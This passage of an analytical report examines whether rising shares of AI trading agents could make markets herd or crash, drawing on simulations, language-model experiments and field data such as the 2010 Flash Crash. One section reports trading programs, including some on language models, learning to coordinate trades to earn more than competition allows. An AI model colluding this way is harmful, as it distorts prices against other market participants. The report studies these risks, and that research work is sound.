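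The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and traders act one after another. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after the first trader buys, because the purchase reveals a hint that the asset is worth 100. If the next trader's hint points to 0, the two hints cancel out, so that trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. Traders never profit from copying others because the price already reflects what those others know.

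In a second version, the market maker thinks it unlikely that anyone has a hint, so he raises the price more slowly. After two purchases in a row, the price is only about 58. A trader who knows that the hints are real should then value the asset at about 69 even if his own hint is bad, so he can expect to profit by buying as the others did.

Across the versions of the experiment, the models followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They traded the same way regardless of their hints in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd. They relied on their own hints even when joining the crowd would have been profitable. Instructions that explained when to join the crowd made them do so more often, but they still tended not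 to.

These results seem to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that capable models tend to follow a majority. But those models had no information of their own, and a language model may follow others mainly in that situation.

Traders can herd by copying each other or by reaching the same conclusion separately, and the experiment covers only the first. A computer gave each agent a separate hint, so the agents' errors were independent. Many copies of one model reading the same news would probably draw the same conclusion and could all sell at once. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this concern but leave it aside.

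The models' good judgement was also fragile, as they made very few rational decisions when the researchers used red for good hints and green for bad ones.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Language models start with knowledge from their training, but many trading programs learn from their own results. One common method is Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each action earns in each situation. After every action, it moves that estimate towards the result it got. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another.

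*Ex Machina* (2026), a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares the two kinds of program in a model of an investment fund. Investors can withdraw their money early or stay, and each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for the rest, as in a bank run. Everybody should withdraw when the fund's investments are weak and stay when they are strong. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so the theory predicts two possible states for the same conditions.

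In this middle range, the Q-learning programs all learned to withdraw when the investments were below a certain strength and to stay when they were above it. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them withdrew. When each language model received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, their predictions became more alike and they behaved much as the theory predicts.

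The fund became fragile when Anand and colleagues added a risk that its investments would fail completely. This should not have mattered, because they kept the expected return the same, and it changed the language models' behavior little. But the Q-learning programs began to withdraw even from strong funds.

The cause is a flaw in how the programs learn. Suppose that withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.3 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, or 1.17 on average. If a program values staying at 1.17 and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, one failure cuts the estimate to 0.59. The program then withdraws nearly every time, so it rarely sees evidence that staying is better. If all the programs learn this way, the outcome looks like a run on a sound fund.

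In the same market, the study finds a sudden change with one type of machine and a gradual change with another. The sudden change is a response to the strength of the fund, not to the share of machines among investors. But the study does show that "AI" is too broad a category to have a single critical share. A market could become more or less prone to runs if one kind of program replaced another, even if no people traded in it before or after. Anand and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that fast machines that share data sources can make the shift from calm to crisis more abrupt.

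### Coordination without communication

Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues in which trading programs learned to coordinate their trades and earn more than they would under competition. Anand and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar behaviour in programs that set prices, including some that run on language models.

Traders can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each unit that either buys raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units, the price reaches 106.7 and each earns about 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 units, each earns 12.5, but the price stops at 105, further from the asset's true value.

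This restraint is a different problem from herding and need not cause a crash by itself, but it could make the departure of the last independent traders matter more than that of the first. Suppose that a third trader also knows the true value and buys whatever amount earns it the most. If the other two still buy 2.5 units each, the third trader's best choice is also 2.5, and all three earn 6.25. Three ordinary competitors would earn the same, so the first two gain nothing from their restraint. In this example, they benefit from coordinating only once the third trader has left. The third trader could be a person or a program that learns differently, and real markets have far more than three traders, so this is only a conjecture about how a market might change near the end of the transition.

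### Between a human market and an all-AI one

The forecasting market shows how much can happen on the way from an all-human market to an all-AI one. Suppose that people expect each gap between price and value to grow by 20 percent, and that machines always forecast the true value. If machines make up a share φ of the market, a bubble grows only if:

1.2 × (1 − φ) > 1.05

Bubbles would then disappear once machines made up more than an eighth of the market. This abrupt improvement would come long before most people had left. Tests of all-human and all-AI markets would correctly show bubbles only in the all-human markets, but they would not show the share of machines at which the change occurs.

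The calculation fails if the machines adapt, and the experiments by Saxena and colleagues suggest that some would. Qwen3-14B is their closest substitute for a human forecaster. Replacing one of six Qwen3-14B copies with Gemini-3-Flash made the market's bubbles sharper. They formed in 6.1 periods instead of 6.6 and halved in 5.9 instead of 8.6. When GPT-5 Mini took the sixth place, bubbles formed more slowly, in 9.2 periods. Markets with six copies of Gemini-3-Flash or six of GPT-5 Mini produced no bubbles.

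## Simulations that vary the share or number of AI traders

In two market simulations from 2026, the share or number of AI traders rises step by step while the rest of the market stays the same. Neither includes people, so the results depend on which other traders the AI agents replace or join.

### Replacing random traders with language models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, prices moved steadily closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced random traders. The value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The models saw recent prices and a slightly noisy estimate of the value. When the models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smallest for the model that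 traded most in response to a given mispricing.

The simulation's pricing rule helps to explain why the improvement was gradual. In each round, the price moves by δ times the net purchases per trader, where δ is the price impact. If models make up a share φ of the market and each trades λ shares for every unit of mispricing, then on average:

new gap = old gap × (1 − δλφ)

With δ at 0.5 and λ at 1.5, a larger share of models only speeds up the correction. The price closes 15 percent of the gap per round when models are a fifth of the market, and 75 percent when they are all of it.

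The formula has a critical point at δλφ = 2. Above it, the price overshoots by more than the original gap and swings more widely each round until traders run out of cash or shares. With δ at 2 and λ at 1.5, that would happen once models made up two thirds of the market. Traders with accurate information could therefore destabilise a market by all correcting the same mistake too forcefully at once. No such transition appeared in the simulation, although price swings grew with the models' share in a version that added harmless commentary.

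In the runs with misleading commentary, each model read eight comments in every round claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average gap instead rose steeply with the models' share, to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. Only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of the models' orders when the commentary was harmless.

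The same increase in the AI share helped or harmed the market depending on what the models read. The study reports no critical share in either case. It tested the misleading commentary at only six AI shares, with three runs each, which is too few to distinguish a steep but continuous change from a jump.

Both results also depend on the comparison with random traders. People know something about an asset's value and read the news, so replacing them with AI would probably help less when information is good, and perhaps do less damage when it is bad.

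### Whether better models make the same mistakes

The claim in the study's title comes from a separate test, in which seven models each decided how much to trade in 64 market situations. After subtracting what the gap between price and value could explain, the remaining parts of the models' decisions moved together more strongly in pairs with higher general ability. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

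This matters because shared deviations don't cancel out. If each trader's deviation has variance σ² and any two traders' deviations have correlation ρ, the average over N traders has variance:

σ² × (1 − ρ) / N + σ² × ρ

Only the first term shrinks as traders are added. In the study, σ² is 0.021 and the second term is 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. The variance is about 0.011 with ten traders and still 0.010 with a thousand. If the deviations were independent, it would fall from 0.002 to 0.00002. The correlation is a reason to expect larger collective errors, but they would grow smoothly with ρ, without a threshold like the one Qiu and Han propose for similarity.

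The evidence on ability is thin. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the usual significance tests overstate the result. A shared deviation could also be a sensible response to a trend or to volatility rather than a mistake. In the market with misleading commentary, Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the wrong direction most often. This fits the title's claim, but three models are too few to establish it.

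The simulation divides net purchases by the number of traders, so the market becomes deeper as traders are added. That would make the simulation well suited to testing whether a change becomes sharper in larger markets, but the study leaves this for future work.

### Agents that sell after the same headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) varies the number of agents. Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. After a misleading headline, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They nearly always sold the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

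Wang and Saxena then placed up to 800 agents with these habits in a one-hour market for an asset worth $100. Each agent decides once every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system takes to reason. The agents start at different times, so their orders are spread over the four minutes. Simple programs called value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. A crash is a price fall of at least 5 percent.

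The headline lowers the price by only 0.1 percent in a market without agents. When the agents had DeepSeek's habits, it caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200 and all runs with 300. The other two models produced similar rates. To check that fixed habits were a fair substitute for a live model, Wang and Saxena let Luna make each decision itself in ten runs with 200 agents. Nine of those runs crashed, the same number as with fixed habits.

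The next table shows how often DeepSeek agents crashed the market when one condition changed at a time, with 30 runs for each figure.

| Change to the market | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Agents decide every minute | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
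| Each agent has its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Timing had the largest effect. When agents decided at different intervals, their sales spread over up to ten minutes, which gave the value traders more time to buy, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents, but not with 400. Spreading sales out therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash, but crashes still happen with enough agents.

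Variety among the agents did not reliably prevent crashes. Markets with a mixture of the three models crashed as often as those with DeepSeek alone, because all three models usually sold after the headline. Giving agents five different investing styles, such as long-term saver or day trader, cut the crash rate to 4 percent with 200 agents, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time.

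Wang and Saxena also added a trading pause modelled on the US rule for large shares. The rule keeps the price within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the headline and either 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started. The sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2 percent.

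The pause did start about twice per run in a faster crash that began with a large outside seller. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the average deepest fall from 17.3 percent to 12.9 percent.

### A capacity limit or a phase transition

Crashes that go from rare to certain between 100 and 300 agents could result from a capacity limit rather than a phase transition. In a phase transition, the change comes from how the agents influence one another. But any market with a fixed amount of buying will fall sharply if enough traders sell at once, even if none of them responds to the others.

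A rough calculation with the simulation's own settings shows how far capacity alone goes. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents. If 200 DeepSeek agents each sell 300 shares, they sell about 56,000 shares over four minutes, or 233 per second. For every dollar that the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares per second. They absorb the sales once the price has fallen by:

233 / 80 = $2.92

With 400 agents, the figure is $5.83. The deepest falls are larger, averaging about 9.6 percent with 400 agents, because orders sometimes bunch together by chance and each order moves the price more when the market is volatile. But nothing special happens at any particular number of agents. The losses in Wang and Saxena's runs are consistent with this. The agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings with 400 agents and 10.5 percent with 800, so doubling the number of agents roughly doubled the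 loss.

Luna provides further evidence. Its agents never sell in response to a falling price, so they cannot trigger one another's sales after the headline, yet they crashed the market almost as often as DeepSeek's.

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to increase market depth and the number of agents together. If the market has a fixed capacity, the number of sellers needed to overwhelm it should rise in proportion to depth. A phase transition should also continue to occur at a stable ratio of agents to depth, but it should become sharper as the market grows.

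Wang and Saxena ran part of this test, with markets two, five and ten times as deep. With 200 agents for each unit of the original depth, 0 to 24 percent of runs crashed, compared with 92 percent in the original market. With 300 agents per unit, 96 to 100 percent crashed. The number of agents needed to cause a crash therefore rises roughly in line with depth, so 200 agents would not be enough to crash a much larger exchange. Wang and Saxena attribute the lower crash rate at 200 agents per unit to larger populations spreading their orders more evenly.

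This result still does not establish a phase transition, because crash frequency is a poor order parameter. In a very large market, the chance bunching of orders would cancel out and the price would fall by almost the same amount in every run. By the calculation above, the fall would reach 5 percent, enough to count as a crash, at about 343 agents per unit of depth. Crash frequency would jump from zero to 100 percent around that point, even though the size of the fall grew smoothly. The jump would come at about 206 agents if a crash meant a fall of 3 percent, and at about 686 if it meant 10 percent, whereas a real critical point would not depend on the definition of a crash. The size of the fall is a better measure, and it shows no jump here.

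A capacity limit can still be dangerous. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents are enough to crash a market five times as deep as the original, and that this number equals about 1 percent of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. However, all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and decide as one model does, which is a demanding condition.

The simulation also adds agents to a market in which the number of value traders stays the same. If AI agents instead replaced value traders one for one, selling would grow while buying shrank, and the price fall would be proportional to φ / (1 − φ), where φ is the AI agents' share. The fall would be four times as large at 80 percent AI agents as at 50 percent, and nine times as large at 90 percent. This would be a steep crossover as the last value traders left, with no critical share below 100 percent.

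### Sales that lead to more sales

Feedback matters more when agents sell in response to a falling price. Wang and Saxena added an outside seller whose sales alone lowered the price by 2.6 percent. DeepSeek agents that were losing money also sold, turning the decline into a crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 agents and 94 percent of runs with 300. Luna agents had no effect.

A larger outside sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents, 13.8 percent with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3 percent with 400 and 23.7 percent with 800. The first 200 agents added 4.6 points to the fall, the next 200 added 3.5, and the 400 after that added 3.2 points per 200. The effect of additional agents therefore shrank, whereas it would have grown if feedback were nearing the critical point at which each round of selling causes an equally large one. One likely reason it shrank is that an agent can sell its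 holding only once.

Faster decisions made this feedback much stronger. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the deepest fall after the same outside sale averaged 35.9 percent, because the agents could react before value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

The result closest to a real break came when Wang and Saxena added a stop-loss, a rule that automatically sells an agent's shares once it has lost 3 percent. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales did the same to others. This chain reaction is a better candidate for a phase transition than the headline crashes, because each sale helps to cause the next. Confirming it would require varying both the number of agents with stop-losses and the market's depth, and looking for a jump in the size of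 the fall. Even if that test found a jump, the cause would be an old trading rule that doesn't need a language model.

### How group size affects agreement

Some experiments vary the number of agents but study opinions, without a market. De Marzo and colleagues let the members of evenly split groups reconsider their choices one at a time. Groups of Llama 3 70B stopped reaching full agreement in a reasonable time beyond about 30 members, GPT-4o beyond about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo beyond about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group they tested. They cite an estimated limit of about 200 for informal human groups.

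This limit is different from the herding equation's critical value for the pull of the majority, J = 1. Above that value a majority can last, but a few members keep dissenting at random. A group of N members becomes unanimous quickly only if J exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for a group of 30. At J = 1.7, the herding equation puts about 96 percent of agents on the same side. A market in which 96 percent of traders wanted to sell would be in serious trouble, even though its traders were not unanimous.

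*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and the same instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the pull of the majority did not weaken in larger groups, and for a DeepSeek model it stayed at about 1.9. Itkin concludes that these models have no critical group size. He estimates a critical size of about 900 for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but does not claim that the exact figures are comparable with the earlier ones.

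The difference is partly one of definition. Itkin's standard is that J stays above 1, which the DeepSeek model meets at any group size. De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity, and a J of 1.9 would be too weak to produce it in groups of more than about 45. Itkin's standard is more useful for markets, where a large majority is enough to move the price.

Itkin also argues that older models fail in large groups because they struggle to detect a small majority in a long list. When he gave GPT-4o the totals for each option, the majority's influence no longer weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely, because their models counted about equally well in short and long lists. If Itkin is right, having many traders does little to protect a market from majority influence, because traders don't have to read a list of everyone's opinions when the price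 already combines other people's orders into one number.

Other kinds of agreement get harder as groups grow. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language models exchange messages to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer any one. The groups often failed even when every agent cooperated, and larger groups did worse, mostly because discussions stalled. But traders can all sell at once without discussing anything, so this weakness would not prevent a crash.

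### Small groups that overturn a convention

A few stubborn agents can sometimes change what everyone else does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. A pair gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group, yet the whole group soon settled on one name, as did groups of 200.

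The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The other agents all switched to that name if there were enough of these added agents, but otherwise the group remained mixed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the share needed in such experiments ranges from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model, compared with 25 percent in an experiment with people.

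This tipping looks more like a phase transition than the headline crashes do, because agents switch in response to other agents, and either name can persist once a group has adopted it. The threshold also persists in large populations. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), as the number of agents grows, the share needed to tip the group approaches the value predicted by a theory of very large populations.

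The threshold depends on who interacts with whom. Passaro and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 agents using response patterns from four models. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the typical threshold was 3 percent if the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest contacts. A stock exchange, where everybody sees the same price, is closer to a population in which all agents can meet. Uneven networks may be a better guide to markets in which most trade passes through a few large dealers.

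Critics have argued that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such games from their training data, and Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The dispute affects how far the results extend to trade, because a group that tips because its members know the naming game might behave differently in an unfamiliar market.

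Trade also lacks the reward for matching that drives these experiments, and a trader who follows the crowd pays a higher price.

The idea of a stubborn minority nevertheless suggests how people's departure could matter. Suppose that a share p of traders are people who know that an asset is overpriced and always sell, while the rest are machines that follow the crowd. The herding equation becomes:

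m = (1 − p) × tanh(Jm) − p

A lasting majority of buyers is possible only if p is below a limit, which is about 3 percent when J is 1.2, 16 percent when J is 2 and 24 percent when J is 3. With J at 2, machines could therefore keep a bubble going only if they made up more than 84 percent of the market. If people returned during such a bubble, most traders would keep buying until people's share reached 16 percent, and then the majority would switch abruptly to selling.

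The market need not change abruptly as people leave. Once their share falls below 16 percent, a bubble becomes possible, but a market in which most traders are selling can stay that way unless something turns enough AI traders into buyers. The push needed to do this gets smaller as more people leave. A market could look unchanged for a long time after it became fragile.

This example assumes that all the people are right and never give in, and it leaves out the rising prices that would deter machines from buying. Real people who sell into a bubble can also run out of shares, or money to cover their losses, before the machines stop buying.

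## Field evidence from markets where machines already do most of the trading

In shares, futures and currencies, programs have already taken over most of the trading that people used to do. If a growing proportion of machines were enough to cause a sudden change, this transition should have produced one. Some exchanges and regulators also recorded who was trading, information that the studies of sub-second price jumps mostly lacked.

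### How much of the trading machines do

Estimates of machines' share of trading depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues used records from EBS, one of the two electronic platforms on which banks did most of their trading in major currencies. By the end of 2007, programs were on at least one side of close to 60 percent of all euro-dollar trading there, but on both sides of only 10 to 15 percent. If each side of a trade counts separately, machines did about 35 to 38 percent of the trading.

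Researchers also disagree about which machines to count. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) counts only the 16 most active accounts in a futures market as high-frequency traders, which leaves out many slower programs. Bellia and colleagues, who studied crashes in French shares, included investment banks that trade at high frequency.

| Market | Date | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
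|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-dollar on EBS | End of 2007 | Trades with a program on at least one side | Nearly 60% | Chaboud and colleagues |
| S&P 500 futures | May 2010 | Volume of 16 high-frequency accounts | 34% | Kirilenko and colleagues |
| 37 leading French shares | 2013 | Trades by high-frequency firms and banks | 82% | Bellia and colleagues |
| US shares | About 2018 | High-frequency volume | 55% | Desagre and colleagues |
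| US government bonds | About 2018 | High-frequency volume | 66% | Desagre and colleagues |
| Currencies | About 2018 | High-frequency volume | Up to 80% | Desagre and colleagues |

Desagre and colleagues cite a 2018 work by Foucault and Moinas for the last three figures. A 2026 CNA commentary, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, puts algorithmic trading at 70 to 80 percent of spot currency trading (trades for prompt delivery), but does not explain how that range was reached.

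These numbers measure who places orders, and people can place very few orders while still making many of the decisions behind them. When a pension fund's managers choose to sell shares and a program splits the sale into hundreds of small orders, for example, every order counts as algorithmic.

### How far AI agents have got

AI agents could take over those decisions too, but large financial firms had barely begun to let them by early 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading and investment, or to decide whom to lend to or insure. The committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, defines advanced AI to include complex deep learning as well as generative and agentic systems.

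One main reason was that firms found such systems too hard to interpret and predict, so the risks of using them for important decisions outweighed the gains. The committee expected this to change, and thought adoption could accelerate sharply once the technology improved. Meng and Chen's model produces a jump in adoption because each institution's choice puts pressure on the others. The committee's reasoning suggests a simpler way for a jump to happen, since many firms waiting for the same improvement in reliability could all switch within a short time without influencing one another.

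The committee also noted that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may ignore the harm to everyone else from a market more prone to sharp moves. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in a letter to Parliament that the Bank was running simulations of AI risks. This testing will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

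Outside regulated firms, AI agents seem to have spread further. The CNA commentary is by a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded anything before he built a trading system in six days with an AI coding tool. The system now trades around the clock without supervision on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. He points out that surveys of banks will miss systems like his.

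He also reports that AI agents operate more than 30 percent of Polymarket's wallets, the accounts that hold traders' money, and that 14 of its 20 most profitable accounts are bots. The first figure comes from the analytics platform LayerHub, and he gives no source for the second. Neither measures AI agents' share of trading, because one person can run many wallets, a wallet may rarely trade, and a profitable bot may follow simple rules without a language model. The figures show that automated accounts are common on Polymarket, but we can't determine from them how much AI agents influence prices.

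Individuals can also enter the market through brokers. Wang and Saxena's comparison with Robinhood implies that the broker had about 150,000 AI trading accounts in September 2026. Again, the number of accounts is weak evidence of how much they trade or how often their owners check on them.

### Whether people will keep supervising

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* argues that the most plausible near-term outcome is "bounded autonomy", in which AI agents advise, monitor markets and carry out limited tasks while people still make or approve the decisions. This fits what the Bank of England committee found in regulated firms. A bank's legal duties and reputation give it good reason to keep a person responsible for a system it cannot predict.

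The paper supports its view mainly with a conceptual framework. Its only empirical part, which it describes as exploratory, examines how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents. The hydrologist's system is a counterexample, since its owner has little reason to keep approving trades. Bounded autonomy therefore seems more likely in banks than among individuals, at least for now.

Bounded autonomy would also protect markets less if people usually accepted the advice. Suppose 100 fund managers use assistants that run on the same model, and each manager rejects one recommendation in twenty. When all the assistants recommend selling, about 95 managers sell. Supervision prevents herding only if managers reject advice often enough and base their decisions on different reasons from those behind the advice.

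The paper also argues that the risk to a market depends less on the models' intelligence than on how varied the agents are, how directly their decisions lead to trades, how many depend on the same infrastructure, and how well supervisors can see what the agents do. If so, two markets with the same share of AI agents could behave very differently.

### A currency market as programs arrived

The EBS records come closest to a field test of the claim. Programs began trading on the platform in 2003 and within about five years took part in most of its trading. Chaboud and colleagues used minute-by-minute data that distinguished human from computer orders. They focused on 2006 and 2007 because programs were a very small part of the market before then.

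"Rise of the Machines: Algorithmic Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market" found that programs' trades resembled one another more than people's did. One example came on 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at about noon, New York time. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets that paid more, and they were rushing to buy yen to repay their loans. During both jumps, programs as a group sold dollars aggressively. People started more trades than programs did, but they bought and sold dollars in almost equal amounts. After noon, people began to buy dollars, and part of the yen's rise reversed.

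This looks like machines herding and people then helping to correct the price. But the yen had jumped for the same reason several times since the late 1990s, so the machines may only have made trades that investors would have rushed to make anyway.

Chaboud and colleagues found no evidence that more algorithmic trading made exchange rates more volatile over the two years as a whole, even though the programs traded similarly. If anything, volatility was slightly lower. Comparing busy and quiet days could have misled them, because volatile days might attract more algorithmic trading. They instead used the capacity for algorithmic trading installed on EBS, which does not respond to a single day's volatility.

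Programs can act alike and still steady a market if they all correct the same pricing error. Suppose one euro costs 1.40 dollars and one dollar costs 115 yen, so a euro should cost 161 yen. If it costs only 160.8, every program that compares the three rates will buy euros with yen, which pushes the price towards 161. The feedback multiplier r is negative here, and the more alike the programs are, the stronger the correction.

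In the 2014 version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues report that algorithmic trading made such mismatches rarer, mostly because programs accepted other traders' mispriced offers. They again find that programs' strategies were highly correlated, but that this correlation did not harm the market, ["at least not on average"]. However, an average over many ordinary days can hide a greater risk of a rare crash.

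Programs also stayed in the market under pressure. When the US government published its monthly employment figures, which often move exchange rates sharply, programs' share of the standing offers fell slightly, then rose over the following hour.

These results are evidence against a sudden deterioration as machines arrive. If volatility had jumped at some share of machines and stayed high, the study should have linked more algorithmic trading to more volatility. But it could not have detected a critical point at 80 or 90 percent, because by the end of 2007 machines accounted for less than 40 percent of euro-dollar trading and somewhat more than half of euro-yen trading, if each side of a trade is counted separately.

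### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of an automated market began at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts rises and falls with the share prices of large US companies. Their price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Over the next 23 minutes, the price rose 6.4 percent.

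The selling program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so its own sales could add to the volume and let it sell faster. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the rule allowed the program to sell nearly eight times as fast.

A simple calculation shows when such a rule would make the program's sales keep growing. If each contract it sells changes hands k times within a minute, that adds k contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09k more. Each round of selling is larger than the last if k is above 1 / 0.09, or about 11, and smaller if k is below it. At 5 percent instead of 9, the threshold would be 20. Fast traders who pass contracts among themselves raise k. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a percentage chosen by a human can set the critical point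 for a group of machines.

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind every trade in these futures from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but rarely held large positions. They classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

Both groups were far too small to absorb the sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the price hit bottom, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Most of these extra contracts were bought by traders who probably sold shares at the same time to hedge, which spread the pressure from futures to the share market. The first part of the crash therefore looks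 like the capacity limit in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where too many sellers overwhelm a fixed amount of buying.

Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders made the fall worse by selling about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. They had also traded quickly in the direction of price moves on the three previous days, when they accounted for 34 percent of purchases from standing offers but 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. Their selling followed a similar pattern when prices fell. In calm conditions, such trading only speeds up small price changes, but when buyers are scarce it can deepen a crash. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

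The published article emphasises that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as the price fell. The usual relationship between their holdings and recent price changes held during the decline, whereas the market makers' did not. A phase transition does not require anyone to behave differently, so the high-frequency traders' consistency is not evidence against one. In the herding equation, every trader follows the same rule on both sides of the critical point.

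Other details are stronger evidence against a phase transition. High-frequency traders accounted for 29 percent of volume on the day of the crash, down from 34 percent over the previous three days. They traded many more contracts because total volume more than doubled, but a sudden rise in their share cannot explain the crash. The price also recovered in less than half an hour while the same machines were still trading. If their share had pushed the market past a critical point, the market should have stayed in its new state for as long as they remained.

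During the crash, the market may instead have briefly entered a second state in which few traders were willing to buy, and a five-second pause was enough to bring it back. One crash is too little evidence to tell this apart from an ordinary shortage of buyers.

### Who starts and deepens crashes in French shares

The 2020 version of Bellia and colleagues' study covers 148 crashes in French shares in 2013, in which prices fell by an average of 1.35 percent over 9.5 minutes.

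The earlier version of the study found that high-frequency traders started about 70 percent of crashes, but this is weak evidence against them because high-frequency firms and banks made 82 percent of all trades. If each crash began with a randomly chosen trade, these traders would start about 82 percent of crashes. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different versions of the study and triggering a crash takes more than a single trade. Still, any evidence against high-frequency traders has to come from how they behaved during the crashes.

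The French records are unusually detailed on this point, because they show whether a firm was trading for itself, for a client or as a market maker. Investment banks trading their own money did most of the early selling. They probably had good information, because prices usually recovered only part of their losses. Market makers then reacted in two different ways:

- In the 121 crashes that hit a single share, the banks' market makers bought on balance. They lost about €2,800 per crash on average. Bellia and colleagues estimate that supplying all the buying the sellers needed would have earned them only about €28.
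- In the 27 crashes that hit several shares at once, they sold on balance, and the price overshot by more. Slower traders did most of the buying and drove most of the recovery.

Such a switch could help produce an abrupt change, because the traders who normally absorb selling start to add to it. However, all 27 simultaneous crashes took place on two days, 17 April and 3 September, so the sample is closer to two events than to 27. In addition, the trigger was how widely the selling had spread, while the machines' share of the market stayed much the same. The latest version of the study, *Do Designated Market Makers Provide Liquidity During Downward Extreme Price Movements?* (2025), still reports the contrast between the two kinds of crash.

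Bellia and colleagues present their results as the opposite of those from the 2010 crash, but both studies could be right about the traders they examined, because they use the term high-frequency trader for different groups. Kirilenko and colleagues included only accounts that held very little at the end of each day, which would exclude a bank that sold heavily to profit from a fall. The French traders most like those 16 accounts are market makers at specialist high-frequency firms. Their net holdings stayed close to zero throughout the crashes, although their changing offers affected prices.

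Both studies show what fast traders do in a crash. Neither compares an automated market with an earlier one run by people, so they don't show whether crashes became more common as fast traders took over.

### How close the market is to a critical point

Physicists have tried to answer that question by measuring the branching ratio, n, the average number of further price moves that one price move directly triggers. It works like r in the feedback multiplier, so one move caused by outside news leads on average to 1 / (1 − n) moves in total, counting itself. The branching ratio is also the fraction of all moves that are triggered by other moves. They estimate it from how price moves cluster in time.

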